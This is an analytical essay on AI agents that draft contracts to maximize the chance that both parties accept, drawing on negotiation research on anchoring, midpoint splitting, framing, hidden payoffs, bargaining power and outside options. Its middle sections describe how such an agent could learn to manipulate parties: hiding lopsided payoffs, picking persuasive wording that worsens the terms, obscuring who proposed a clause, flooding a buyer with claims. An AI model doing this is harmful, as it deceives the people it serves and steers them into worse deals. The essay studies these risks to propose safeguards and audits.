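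Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, ran three experiments in which the side that made the first offer got the better outcome. The opening figure also strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that was inconsistent with the opening offer, such as the opponent's alternatives or reservation price. A neutral agent could therefore ask both parties to think about each other's alternatives before either names a figure.

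*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, making the first offer improved a negotiator's result by about 0.4 standard deviations. Ambitious first offers brought the negotiators who made them much better prices than moderate ones did, but they also led to fewer deals and left the other side less satisfied. In two new experiments, anger explained both drawbacks. All the effects became smaller as the number and variety of issues grew, so an opening figure may have less influence on a supply contract with many clauses than on the price of a used car.

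If extreme offers make people angry, an agent that wants a yes has no reason to send one, which seems to offer some protection. But the anchor doesn't have to be the draft itself. The agent could mention that suppliers in this industry often ask for a payment of 60, and then propose 45. *Win-Win in Distributive Negotiations* gives some support to this worry. Its four experiments, with 1,522 participants, found that one way of framing an offer could make recipients more satisfied while also benefiting the negotiator economically. The framing took advantage of the fact that how extreme an offer seems is partly subjective, though its success depended on the negotiators' power. An agent that searches for acceptable wording could easily arrive at the same technique.

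Data from real sales also show that people like to meet in the middle. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings and found that buyers and sellers tended to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. This preference can make a more generous offer do worse. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) reports that sellers accepted offers of 55% of their most recent asking price less often than offers of 50%.

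That dip breaks the first condition in the proof that the most acceptable draft is efficient, because here a party is less likely to accept a deal that is worth more to it. The eBay figures come from ordinary sales, not a randomized experiment, so some of the dip may reflect differences between the buyers who make the two kinds of offer. But the preference for the midpoint also appears outside eBay. Larsen, Keniston and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found it in seven settings, including injury insurance claims, auto rickshaw rides and trade tariff talks. They also showed that fully rational bargainers with private information could behave this way, although many other patterns would be just as consistent with rationality. Accepting the midpoint may therefore be a sensible convention rather than a mistake.

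The parties can shift the midpoint because they set the two numbers themselves. Suppose the supplier and the buyer have agreed on the dates worth 160 and only the side payment is left to settle. If the supplier asks for 50 and the buyer offers nothing, the midpoint is a payment of 25, which leaves the supplier with 105 and the buyer with 55. If the buyer had instead opened by asking the supplier for 50, the midpoint would have been no payment, and each side would have had 80. Backus and Tadelis point out that anyone who expects the other side to split the difference has a reason to open with an extreme demand. An agent trained on these negotiations would learn to propose the midpoint, which would favor whichever party had made the more extreme opening demand.

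### Hidden totals and hidden origins

A buyer who sees only its own side of the deal knows that it gets 35, which beats the 30 it could get elsewhere. If it also sees that the supplier gets 125, it learns that the supplier is taking 95 of the 100 in surplus, and some buyers who would otherwise accept the deal would then refuse it. Similarly, a responder in the ultimatum game who doesn't know how much the proposer is dividing can't tell a mean offer from a generous share of a small amount, and so has less reason to take offense. In Herreiner and Puppe's experiment, too, people insisted on equality less often when they couldn't see both payoffs.

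An agent that controls what each party sees could therefore learn to display both payoffs when they are nearly equal and omit them when they aren't. The buyer's acceptance would still show that it prefers 35 to walking away, but not that it would accept the division if it saw both payoffs.

An agent sometimes has a legitimate reason to keep payoffs secret. A supplier may have told it in confidence how badly it needs early payment, and the agent can't tell the buyer how much the supplier gains without revealing this. It can still tell both sides what rule it used to divide the surplus. Saying "You each gain the same amount" reveals much less than the full figures, and an agent that split the surplus 95 to 5 couldn't honestly say it.

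People also judge a term partly by who they think proposed it. They tend to discount a concession that comes from an opponent, which is called reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988, according to Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation*. In a later experiment, participants rated an Israeli government proposal lower when researchers told them it came from a Palestinian source.

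Reactive devaluation makes people refuse good deals, so an agent that overcomes it can help both sides. Choosing the delivery date is worth 80 to the buyer whether the supplier, the agent or the buyer's own staff suggested it. The buyer might accept the trade more often when the draft begins "As you requested, you choose the delivery date". If the buyer did request this, the sentence is true and does no harm.

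But knowing who asked for a term can be useful. If the supplier asked for a clause that limits its liability for late deliveries, the buyer has good reason to read the clause closely. An agent that calls the clause standard drafting may get the buyer to accept sooner by hiding that the supplier asked for it.

### Selection without intent

Nobody has to tell the agent to manipulate people for any of this to happen. It is enough that the agent chooses the wording along with the terms. Write x for the terms and w for the wording. The agent then chooses

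x and w to make p1(x, w) × p2(x, w) as large as possible

where p1 and p2 are the chances that the supplier and the buyer accept. Imagine that the acceptance model predicts these chances of both sides saying yes in the equal case:

| Terms | Plain list of terms | Best wording the agent can find |
|---|---|---|
| Each side wins the issue it values more (80 each) | 88% | 90% |
| Both issues split midway (50 each) | 80% | 94% |

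When the agent presents terms as a plain list, it proposes the trade. Once it can search for persuasive wording, it switches to the midway split, perhaps because "you meet each other exactly halfway" is easy to agree with. Each party loses 30, and the company's acceptance rate rises by six percentage points. The agent can do this without any concept of deception, because it keeps phrases that get drafts signed more often, regardless of why they work.

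Something similar happened among human sellers on eBay. Until May 2016, bargainers on the German site couldn't attach messages to their offers, although those on the US site could. Backus and Tadelis report that when eBay introduced messages in Germany, negotiations became 7% more likely to succeed for bargainers who chose to send one. The effect built up over about four weeks as sellers, who negotiate repeatedly, changed what they wrote. Early messages that resembled the sellers' later ones were already more successful, which suggests that sellers were learning what worked.

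The habits that sellers learned seem harmless. Experienced sellers were polite but less effusive, and they drew attention to fees that buyers might not expect. Selecting for acceptance can produce more honest messages when unpleasant surprises ruin deals. But a phrase that distracted buyers from a fee would have spread the same way if it had led to more sales.

People are also rather bad at exploiting frames. In four experiments, participants could choose between two descriptions of the same ultimatum game, and they consistently failed to pick the one that would earn them more. An AI agent doesn't need good intuitions about framing if it can try thousands of phrasings and record how often each one is accepted.

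### How persuasive AI systems have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study that compares AI systems with skilled people at persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

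The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they provide. They wrote replies of almost 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limit reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell the true claims from the false ones.

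The last experiment is closer to a contract because people decided what to do with real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers who had worked with a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Participants also found the AI system more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

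This experiment offers only limited evidence about contracts. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade people and gave them a strategy that earlier research had found effective, so the experiment doesn't show which strategies a system would develop if it were trained to collect signatures. A company that stands to lose thousands of dollars may also be much harder to persuade than someone deciding about a pound, especially if a lawyer reads the draft. And a larger gift to charity isn't a mistake, so the experiment shows that AI can change how people use their money but not that it makes them choose badly.

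The persuasion also wears off. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. This may be reassuring in a political campaign, but it's worrying for a buyer with a two-year contract, who is still bound by the terms after the arguments stop being persuasive.

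The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to adapt the wording to each party. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews the research and cites one study in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization made only a small difference. Facts and evidence seem to matter more than personalization, both in that review and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

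The obvious danger with an agent that drafts contracts is therefore that it will attach a long supporting memo. A buyer given dozens of reasons to sign may well be impressed, and probably won't check them all. Limiting the length of the agent's explanations would be an easy precaution. In conversation, a similar limit removed the AI systems' advantage over the best human persuaders, but these experiments don't show how well it would work for contracts.

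### Every proposal needs some frame

Someone who designs negotiation software might reply that every proposal frames the deal somehow. It has to put one issue first, and it has to compare the deal with something or leave the parties to find their own comparison. Neale and Bazerman themselves write that there is often little objective about the choice of a reference point. Even a bare table of payoffs encourages people to compare totals instead of gains. The designer may therefore ask why the agent shouldn't use the frame that gets a good deal signed.

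People who react to how a deal is presented may be reacting sensibly. On eBay, sellers who ask for a round price such as $300 get first offers that are 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who ask for a similar but more precise price. Backus and Tadelis report that the round-price sellers are also 15% to 25% more likely to sell, so they aren't simply losing money to a bias, as it once seemed. The researchers' explanation is that sellers use a round price to signal that they will take less in exchange for a better chance of a sale, and buyers who respond with lower offers have understood the signal correctly.

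These replies are right that neutral wording doesn't exist, but they don't justify choosing whatever wording gets the most signatures. What a party will have if it refuses is always relevant to its decision to sign. The agent can compare the deal with that outcome for both parties in every draft, even when the deal's advantage over refusing is small or negative. This may still influence them, since people could react differently to another comparison, but the agent hasn't picked the comparison for its effect on their answer. It can add other comparisons, such as with the old contract or an equal division, if it treats both parties alike. An agent doesn't treat them alike if it tells the buyer about the old contract and the supplier about an equal division because those comparisons make the deal look better to each, even if every number is correct.

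An encouraging frame is easiest to justify when the deal is clearly better than refusing and loss aversion is the main obstacle. The supplier who dislikes giving up 10 to gain 15 is better off if the agent draws attention to the net gain. To judge whether a deal meets these conditions, the agent must look at what it is worth to the supplier, because predicted acceptance doesn't measure that.

### Fixing the terms before the wording

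The simplest protection is to take the choice of terms away from whatever writes the text. A company could set up its agent as follows:

1. One component chooses the terms. It works only with numbers, such as the parties' weights and outside options, and it uses predictions of how people respond to a standard, plain description.
2. The company fixes those terms.
3. A language model writes the explanation. It can make the text clearer, but it can't change the terms or leave out the comparison with each party's outside option.

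In the earlier example, this agent would compare 88% with 80% and propose the trade. Its choice of wording would then raise the chance of acceptance to 90% without changing what either party gets.

The order helps only if the first component's data don't confound a deal's terms with its presentation. If the company's records contain midway splits that came with persuasive explanations and trades that came as plain tables, a model trained on them will attribute the effect of the explanations to the splits. The company therefore needs some data on how people respond to randomly chosen terms that are described plainly. Even then, people will have their own reference points. A buyer may remember last year's price, and both sides will remember each other's opening demands.

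Fixing the terms also doesn't protect a party from a bad deal. If the first component chooses a deal worth 25 to a buyer who could get 30 elsewhere, a skillful explanation can still persuade the buyer to sign it.

### Testing whether a yes survives rewording

The company should also test how much the answers depend on the wording. It can write several accurate descriptions of the same terms and send each to a randomly chosen group of similar customers. One description might compare the deal with the old contract, another with the outside option and a third with an equal division. Each customer should see only one version, because anyone who saw two would notice that the terms hadn't changed and try to answer consistently.

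All versions must contain the same facts. If one mentions a fee and the others don't, a difference in acceptance may show only that people care about the fee. To test the effect of hidden totals, the company would give every group the same description and also tell some groups the other side's payoff. This tests disclosure, since a party that changes its mind has learned something new.

The company needs about 200 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 90% to 80%. It should also test the wording the agent chooses on people whose answers the agent hasn't used. If an agent tries 100 wordings on 50 people each, and the true acceptance rate is 70% for every wording, the highest observed rate will still be around 86% by chance.

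Suppose the results for two deals look like this:

| Deal | Compared with the old contract | Compared with an equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and buyer get 80 each | 92% of buyers accept | 89% of buyers accept |
| Supplier gets 125, buyer gets 35 | 85% of buyers accept | 40% of buyers accept |

Buyers accept the equal deal under either description, so their answers are reasonable evidence that they want it. They accept the lopsided deal 85% of the time under one description and 40% under the other. Neither is the true figure, because the acceptance rate for this deal mostly measures the wording, and the company should stop using it to justify the deal.

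But the company shouldn't reject every draft that fails under its least attractive description. That would rule out the exchange of 10 for 15, because a loss-averse supplier will refuse it whenever the description emphasizes the loss. When the answer depends on the description, the company has to judge the deal by what it is worth to each party compared with having no deal. It should improve the wording if that value is clearly positive and change the terms if it's negative.

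With a single large contract, the company has no groups to compare, but the agent can still show each party a second, less flattering description of the deal before they sign and ask whether their answer is the same. For the lopsided deal, the buyer would read that it gains 5 over its outside option and that an equal division would have given it 45 more. Some buyers will sign anyway, perhaps because they need the goods next week, and their acceptance is then much better evidence that they want the deal.

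Rewording a deal can't reveal a mistake that people make under every description of it. A negotiator with fixed-pie bias may distrust a good trade however the agent explains it, and a buyer who wrongly believes there is no other supplier may accept a bad deal however the company describes it.

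## Does maximizing acceptance entrench unequal bargaining power?

An agent that maximizes acceptance proposes whatever each party seems to need in order to sign, so a party gets more if it has a better alternative, expects more or seems hard to please. A party that is already strong may have all these advantages. A buyer that underestimates its alternatives will accept a worse deal than it has to, and an agent that learns this from the buyer's answers will offer it less, even if nobody has told the agent to favor the supplier.

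### Why the stronger side gets more

If the agent knows only that each party's minimum lies somewhere above its outside option, maximizing acceptance gives the supplier 100 and the buyer 60 in the unequal case, just as the Nash solution does. Any objection to this effect of better alternatives therefore applies to both rules. Someone who thinks the supplier's alternatives shouldn't get it a better deal has to reject both, or measure the gains from a different disagreement point.

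Maximizing acceptance can give a party less than the Nash solution would if that party underestimates its alternatives. Suppose the buyer in the unequal case thinks it could get only 10 elsewhere, when it could really get 20. If the agent learns that the buyer's minimum may be as low as 10, the draft most likely to be accepted gives the buyer 55 and the supplier 105. The Nash solution still gives the buyer 60 because it starts from what the buyer could really get elsewhere.

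An agent that applied the Nash solution would also propose 55 if it asked the buyer for its outside option and believed the answer. But if it then saw a competing quote, it would learn that the answer was wrong and would have to change its proposal to keep applying the Nash solution. An acceptance-maximizing agent has no such reason to change its proposal, because it correctly predicts that the buyer will sign for 55, and more data on this buyer would only confirm that prediction.

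A party can also gain by seeming harder to please than it is. Suppose the supplier would in fact sign any draft worth at least 60 to it, and the buyer's minimum could be anywhere from 20 to 120. The supplier's results depend on what its past answers have led the agent to believe:

| Supplier's minimum, according to the agent | Supplier and buyer get | Chance that the buyer accepts | Supplier's average gain |
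|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60, which is true | 60 and 100 | 80% | 0 |
| Anywhere from 60 to 120 | 100 and 60 | 40% | 16 |
| Anywhere from 80 to 120 | 110 and 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Exactly 120 | 120 and 40 | 20% | 12 |

A completely candid supplier gains nothing, because the agent knows the supplier will accept 60 and offers the rest to the buyer to secure its agreement. The supplier does better if the agent is unsure how much the supplier needs, but it can take this too far, because the buyer refuses more often as its own share shrinks. If the agent knows that the buyer will accept anything above 20, that risk disappears, and the supplier could insist on 139 and still get every contract signed. Pretence is therefore most profitable against a party that has been honest about how little it needs.

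To build this reputation, the supplier has to refuse some good drafts. Turning down a deal worth 100 costs it 40. A large supplier that expects to sign dozens of contracts through the same agent can treat that loss as an investment, while a small firm that needs parts next week can't.

A party can gain by lying under the Nash solution too. If the supplier claims an outside option of 80 and the agent believes it, the supplier gets 110. But the agent can ask to see the other offer, whereas no document shows the least that a party would be content with.

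### Whether people change their answers to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, showed that people playing the ultimatum game were more likely to hold out for a fair share when they thought they were training an AI, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that their answers no longer trained it. Participants decided whether to accept offers of $1 to $6 from other people or an AI. The study included five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

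The participants seem to have wanted the AI to learn fairness, so this isn't evidence that they were pretending for profit. An earlier paper by the same researchers is titled *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. An acceptance model that learned from their answers would propose more even splits, which could help weaker parties. But refusing a dollar or two to make a point costs little. If only the parties that can afford to lose a contract refuse unfair offers, the agent will learn to treat those parties better.

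### Pay requests on a hiring platform

The best evidence on low expectations comes from Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers and other technology workers. Candidates had to post the salary they wanted along with their résumé. Companies then applied to candidates, bidding a salary before any interview. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) studied more than 110,000 candidates and 460,000 bids.

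Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, or about $3,830 a year. The gap was around 1% among people with up to four years of experience and close to 5% among those with more than ten. Companies bid 2.2% less for women than for men with comparable résumés, but this difference disappeared when Roussille also controlled for the requested salary. Three-quarters of bids were exactly what the candidate had asked for. Among the 7,582 people who received a final offer, the pay gap was 1.4%, and the salaries they had requested explained nearly all of it.

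An acceptance-maximizing agent would have good reason to do what these companies did, though they weren't using one. If a man asks for $120,000 and a woman with the same résumé asks for $116,500, offering each what they asked for is a good way to get both to accept, and the agent could do this without knowing anyone's sex.

In mid-2018 Hired.com began pre-filling the desired-salary box, which had been empty, with the median bid that candidates with the same job title, location and experience had received over the previous year. Roussille compared software engineers in San Francisco before and after the change, using data on more than 40,000 candidates. Women asked for 3.2% more than before, while men's requests hardly changed. The gender gap in requests disappeared, and so did the gap in bids, which had been 2.5% in this group. Final offers showed a similar pattern, but there were too few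 of them to be sure.

Roussille concludes that women had underestimated what the market would pay for their résumés and that the suggested median corrected this. If women had been asking for less on purpose, for instance to improve their chances of getting a job, the suggestion shouldn't have changed their requests so much. Candidates also didn't simply leave the suggested number in the box.

Companies kept bidding for women who asked for more. Candidates received 4.8 bids on average, and Roussille's estimate rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 bids for women relative to men. So employers had already been willing to pay the higher salaries, and women's lower requests had saved them money without being necessary for a deal.

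This result may not hold where employers compete less for workers or where women raise their requests by more. Employers were competing hard for these engineers, and the women's requests rose by only a few percent. Candidates who asked for much more than their résumés suggested received fewer bids. The study also had no group of San Francisco engineers who kept the empty box, so the comparison assumes that nothing else changed for women at the same time. Roussille did check that the résumés of men and women joining the site hadn't shifted in a way that could explain the result.

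An earlier attempt by the same company backfired. The World Economic Forum's *Sharing salary data would help close the gender gap, right?* (2017) reports that in a test with thousands of users, the gap between men's and women's salary requests grew when Hired showed candidates a range of average salaries for people with their skills and experience. A range leaves candidates to decide where they belong in it, which may be why a single figure worked better. An agent that tries to correct a party's expectations should therefore test how it presents the information.

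### Who expects too little

Low expectations are not spread randomly across the population, so they can make the weak weaker as well as cost people money. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German workers how their pay would change if they had to move to another employer, and compared the answers with estimates of the actual change. Workers who could expect a 10% raise thought they would get about 1%. They seemed to judge the whole job market by their current wage.

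This mistake most harms people who are already underpaid. According to a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, workers at a fairly low-paying employer (the 25th percentile) underestimated their outside option by about 10 percentage points. Suppose someone earns $80,000 and could get $88,000 elsewhere, but expects only $80,800. An acceptance-maximizing agent drafting this person's new contract could propose $82,000, and the worker would probably accept. The worker would then judge the market by that salary, so the next proposal could be low too. An agent that measured gains from the worker's real alternative would propose at least $88,000.

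The mistake can at least be corrected. When Jäger and colleagues told a random group of workers what similar people earned, the workers revised their estimates of what they could earn elsewhere. For each 10-percentage-point rise in a worker's estimate, the stated chance of quitting rose by 2.6 points. These were answers at the end of an online survey, so nobody knows how many of these workers would have left or asked for more.

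### Project Deal and unequal representation

A party's results may also depend on the AI system that negotiates for it. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. In two markets, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees exchanged their goods under the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't know which market was real until the end.

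People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

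The participants didn't seem to notice, even though they could compare their results from all four markets before answering a survey. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, complaints from each side could have canceled out in the average, but the satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

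Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, about $1 of the difference remained, too little to distinguish from zero. As on Hired.com, the opening request seems to have mattered most. Other evidence suggests instructions do matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them, and the results varied more than when people negotiated directly.

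Project Deal tested unequal representation, not an acceptance target, but it is relevant to a neutral agent that learns from deals like these. The agent would treat $38 for the broken bike as evidence of what that seller accepts, even though the price also reflected which model sold it. If the parties later let their own assistants talk to the neutral agent, a weak assistant might make its client seem willing to accept poor terms.

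Price gaps also appear with models other than Anthropic's and outside a friendly office market. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bought and sold consumer goods, and the side with the less capable agent did worse whether it was buying or selling. The study warns about shoppers who rely on a small model on their phone to bargain with merchants that run large ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposed remedies, a basic level of service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, neither is likely to solve the problem easily. It leaves open whether this kind of inequality is worse than the kinds people already live with.

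### The cost of ignoring power

A defender of the acceptance target can reply that a proposal doesn't help the weaker side if the stronger side refuses it. Suppose the buyer in the earlier unequal case would sign anything worth more than 20, while the supplier's minimum could be anywhere from 60 to 120. An agent that sympathized with the buyer might propose 80 for each side. The buyer would then gain 60 if the supplier accepted, but that would happen only one time in three, for an average gain of 20. The most acceptable proposal gives the buyer a gain of 40 and the supplier accepts it two times in three, for an average of about 27. The buyer is better off with the less generous proposal because it has only its outside option when the supplier refuses.

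This is a strong argument for taking real alternatives into account. It also weakens the objection about low expectations. Suppose the buyer wrongly expects only 10 elsewhere, so the draft gives it 55 instead of 60 and gives the supplier 105. The supplier's chance of accepting then rises from 67% to 75%. The buyer gets 5 less from each signed deal, but because more deals are signed, its average gain over its true outside option falls only from 26.7 to 26.3.

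The argument fails when the stronger side would have signed anyway. If the supplier is sure to accept 100, giving it 105 costs the buyer 5 without making the deal more likely. Employers on Hired.com seem to have been in that position, since they kept bidding when women asked for 3% more. Defenders of acceptance therefore need to show that the stronger party would be less likely to sign without the weaker party's concession. The weaker party's willingness to concede doesn't show this.

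The defense doesn't apply when a party bluffs. If a supplier has refused good drafts to look tough, the agent overestimates what the supplier needs in order to sign. It then gives the supplier more of the joint value to prevent a refusal that wouldn't have happened, which makes the buyer more likely to refuse. Some deals fail as a result, so the agent does worse even at getting proposals accepted.

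### An audit of who gets the surplus

A company could check whether its agent does this by comparing parties that have equally good outside options. If two groups of buyers could each get 20 elsewhere and bargain over similar contracts with similar suppliers, they should gain about the same. If one group regularly gains less, a difference in outside options can't be the reason.

The company must estimate the parties' outside options independently, because if it relied on what they report, the audit would miss the mistakes it is meant to find. Jäger and colleagues estimated workers' alternatives from the pay of former coworkers who found new jobs after a brief period out of work, and checked the results with a machine-learning prediction based on job changes across Germany. For supply contracts, the company could use competing quotes or the prices that similar customers pay.

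The company should then report two figures for each group, the average surplus in signed deals and the average over all proposals, counting refusals as zero. In the example above, the misinformed buyers lose 5 per signed deal but only about 0.4 per proposal, so the average over all proposals would hide the transfer to the supplier if reported alone. Reporting only signed deals could hide that a group often ends up with no contract. If results typically vary by about 20 from one proposal to the next, the company needs around 250 proposals per group to have a good chance of detecting an average gap of 5.

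Finding out whether lower requests cause lower bids takes an experiment, because statistical controls alone may mislead. In Roussille's analysis, controlling for the requested salary removed the gap between men's and women's bids, but it also removed nearly all of the advantage that employed candidates had over unemployed ones. Unemployed candidates may request less because they know employers will offer them less, so this result doesn't show that they get lower bids merely because they ask for less. The change to the form was much better evidence because it altered the requests themselves.

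The company could similarly give randomly chosen parties accurate figures on their alternatives before the agent drafts anything. If their surplus rises and the other side signs as often as before, low expectations were costing them money without making deals more likely. To test whether toughness is rewarded, the company could have the agent draft each contract twice, once with the party's own past refusals in the data and once without them. A supplier that gets much more in the first version is benefiting from its record. This wouldn't prove that the supplier was pretending, since some really are hard to please, but the company could leave each party's own refusals out of the agent's predictions. That would remove most of the reason to fake refusals, though it would also make the predictions less accurate.

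The audit should also check whether the model favors a role. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers received 32% to 40% of the realized surplus with OpenAI's models, about half with Google's and 70% to 73% with Qwen. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini did poorly when selling a house, even when it had the stronger bargaining position. A company can test whether its own agent favors a role by giving it the same contract twice with the labels "buyer" and "supplier" exchanged. If the split of the surplus changes with the labels, the difference comes from the model's treatment of the roles rather than the acceptance target.

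It should run the same checks on an agent that uses the Nash solution with verified outside options. If both agents produce the same gap, replacing the acceptance target won't close it. If only the acceptance-maximizing agent produces it, the target is probably the cause.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would miss a disadvantage created by other employers. If most employers offer women less, women have worse alternatives, and the audit will compare them with men whose alternatives are equally bad. It will find no gap, although the women would have had better alternatives if other employers had treated them equally.

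## Real outside options or a normative baseline as the reference point

An agent can correct for such a disadvantage by measuring gains from what people ought to be able to get elsewhere. Suppose an employer values the work of two equally good engineers, a man and a woman, at $140,000 a year each, and gains nothing if it doesn't hire them. The man could earn $120,000 elsewhere, but the woman could earn only $116,000 because other employers discriminate. If the agent equally splits the surplus over their real outside options, it proposes $130,000 for him and $128,000 for her, so half of the $4,000 gap caused by discrimination elsewhere carries over into the new contracts. If the agent instead uses $120,000 as the baseline for both, it proposes $130,000 for each.

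The second method uses a normative baseline. It removes the gap, but somebody has to decide what the woman is entitled to, and the employer must still prefer the result to no deal.

### How the reference point changes the deal

With side payments, the earlier formula for equal gains can also be written in terms of the two reference points:

supplier's payoff = 80 + half of (supplier's reference point − buyer's reference point)

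The buyer gets the rest of the 160. Raising one side's reference point by 10 therefore moves 5 from the other side to it.

| Reference points of supplier and buyer | Supplier and buyer get | Supplier's real outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Real options of 60 and 20 | 100 and 60 | 60 |
| Equal entitlements of 30 and 30 | 80 and 80 | 60 |
| Real options of 90 and 20 | 115 and 45 | 90 |
| Equal entitlements of 30 and 30 | 80 and 80, which the supplier refuses | 90 |

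The deal here depends only on the difference between the two reference points. Entitlements of 30 each lead to the same deal as entitlements of 50 each or none at all, so parties who agree that their claims are equal don't need to settle how large those claims are.

If the agent starts from equal entitlements, it proposes 80 for each side, which works as long as neither can get more elsewhere. If the supplier can get 90 elsewhere, it walks away and the buyer is left with 20. The buyer would have received 45 if the agent had started from both sides' real outside options.

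### Should a better alternative earn a better deal?

The economist Ken Binmore argues that agreements don't last if they ignore the parties' real power. A supplier that can get 90 elsewhere won't sign for 80, and if the better offer arrives after it has signed, it will look for a way out or demand new terms. But a supplier whose best alternative is worth 60 has no reason to abandon a deal worth 80, even if it would prefer 100. So the need for a lasting agreement rules out deals worth less than a party's outside option, but it doesn't show that this supplier should get 100.

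Another argument for using real options is that each side gives up its outside option when it signs. If a deal is worth 80 to each side, the supplier gains only 20 because it gives up a contract worth 60, while the buyer gains 60 because it gives up only 20. An agent that treats both as starting from 30 ignores half of what the supplier gives up.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected "to each according to his threat advantage" as a principle of justice. The supplier may have a better alternative than the buyer because it works harder, because it is the only licensed firm in the region, or because the buyer lost its other supplier in a fire. None of these reasons seems to give the supplier a stronger moral claim to the gains the two firms create together. The supplier must get at least 60 to cover its cost of signing, but that doesn't justify giving the buyer less of the remaining 100 just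 because it would suffer more without a deal.

The philosopher David Gauthier takes a position between these two. He lets people bargain from their advantages, except for those they gained by making others worse off. Suppose the buyer could have got 50 from a rival supplier, until the supplier in our example paid the rival not to deal with the buyer. The buyer's real option is now 20. An agent that follows Gauthier would still use 50 as the buyer's reference point and propose 85 for the supplier and 75 for the buyer, instead of 100 and 60. If the rival had gone bankrupt instead, the buyer's reference point would stay at 20.

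This seems a reasonable way to treat threats and sabotage, but it is hard for a program to apply. The agent has to know why the buyer's alternatives are poor, and the supplier won't volunteer that it paid off a competitor. This approach also treats two buyers with equally poor alternatives differently, depending on who caused the problem. And it may not help the woman who faces discrimination from other employers, because the employer she is negotiating with has done nothing to worsen her alternatives.

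Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, group Binmore's 2005 theory with egalitarian ones. In that theory, people bargain behind a veil of ignorance, which gives them equal bargaining power, so the outcome doesn't simply favor the stronger party. They also include Gauthier's theory, because his bargainers start from a position that keeps them from exploiting their power.

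### An outside option as a floor

Economists have another reason to doubt that a supplier should get 100 because it has an alternative worth 60. When bargainers can keep talking, one side's threat to leave is believable only if leaving is better for that side than staying.

Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish two ways talks can fail. In a deadlock, the parties keep refusing each other's offers and nobody leaves. In a breakdown, one party leaves for good and both take their outside options. The two can have very different payoffs. For example, the supplier and the buyer may earn nothing from their joint business while they argue, but either could end the talks and take its outside option of 60 or 20.

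To see why this matters, suppose the two firms take turns making offers and the 160 shrinks by 5% each time one of them refuses. Let k be the share that the firm making the offer can keep. A firm that refuses gets to make the next offer and keep the same share of a total that is 5% smaller. It will therefore accept if

1 − k = 0.95 × k

so k is about 51.3%. The first firm to make an offer gets 82 and the other gets 78. As the loss from each refusal becomes smaller, the split approaches 80 each.

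Now suppose the buyer offers 78 and the supplier threatens to take its alternative of 60 unless it gets 100. The buyer can ignore this, because the supplier would lose 18 by carrying out the threat. If the alternative is worth 90 instead, the threat is real, so the buyer has to offer 90 and keeps 70.

This is the outside option principle. An outside option sets a floor under what a party gets, but has no effect on the split unless the party would otherwise get less than that floor. (Another name for it is the deal-me-out solution, which Navarro and Veszteg (2020) list among the topics of *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*.) It gives different results from splitting the surplus over outside options:

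| Outside options of supplier and buyer | Equal gains over outside options | Outside options as floors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 |
| 60 and 20 | 100 and 60 | 80 and 80 |
| 90 and 20 | 115 and 45 | 90 and 70 |

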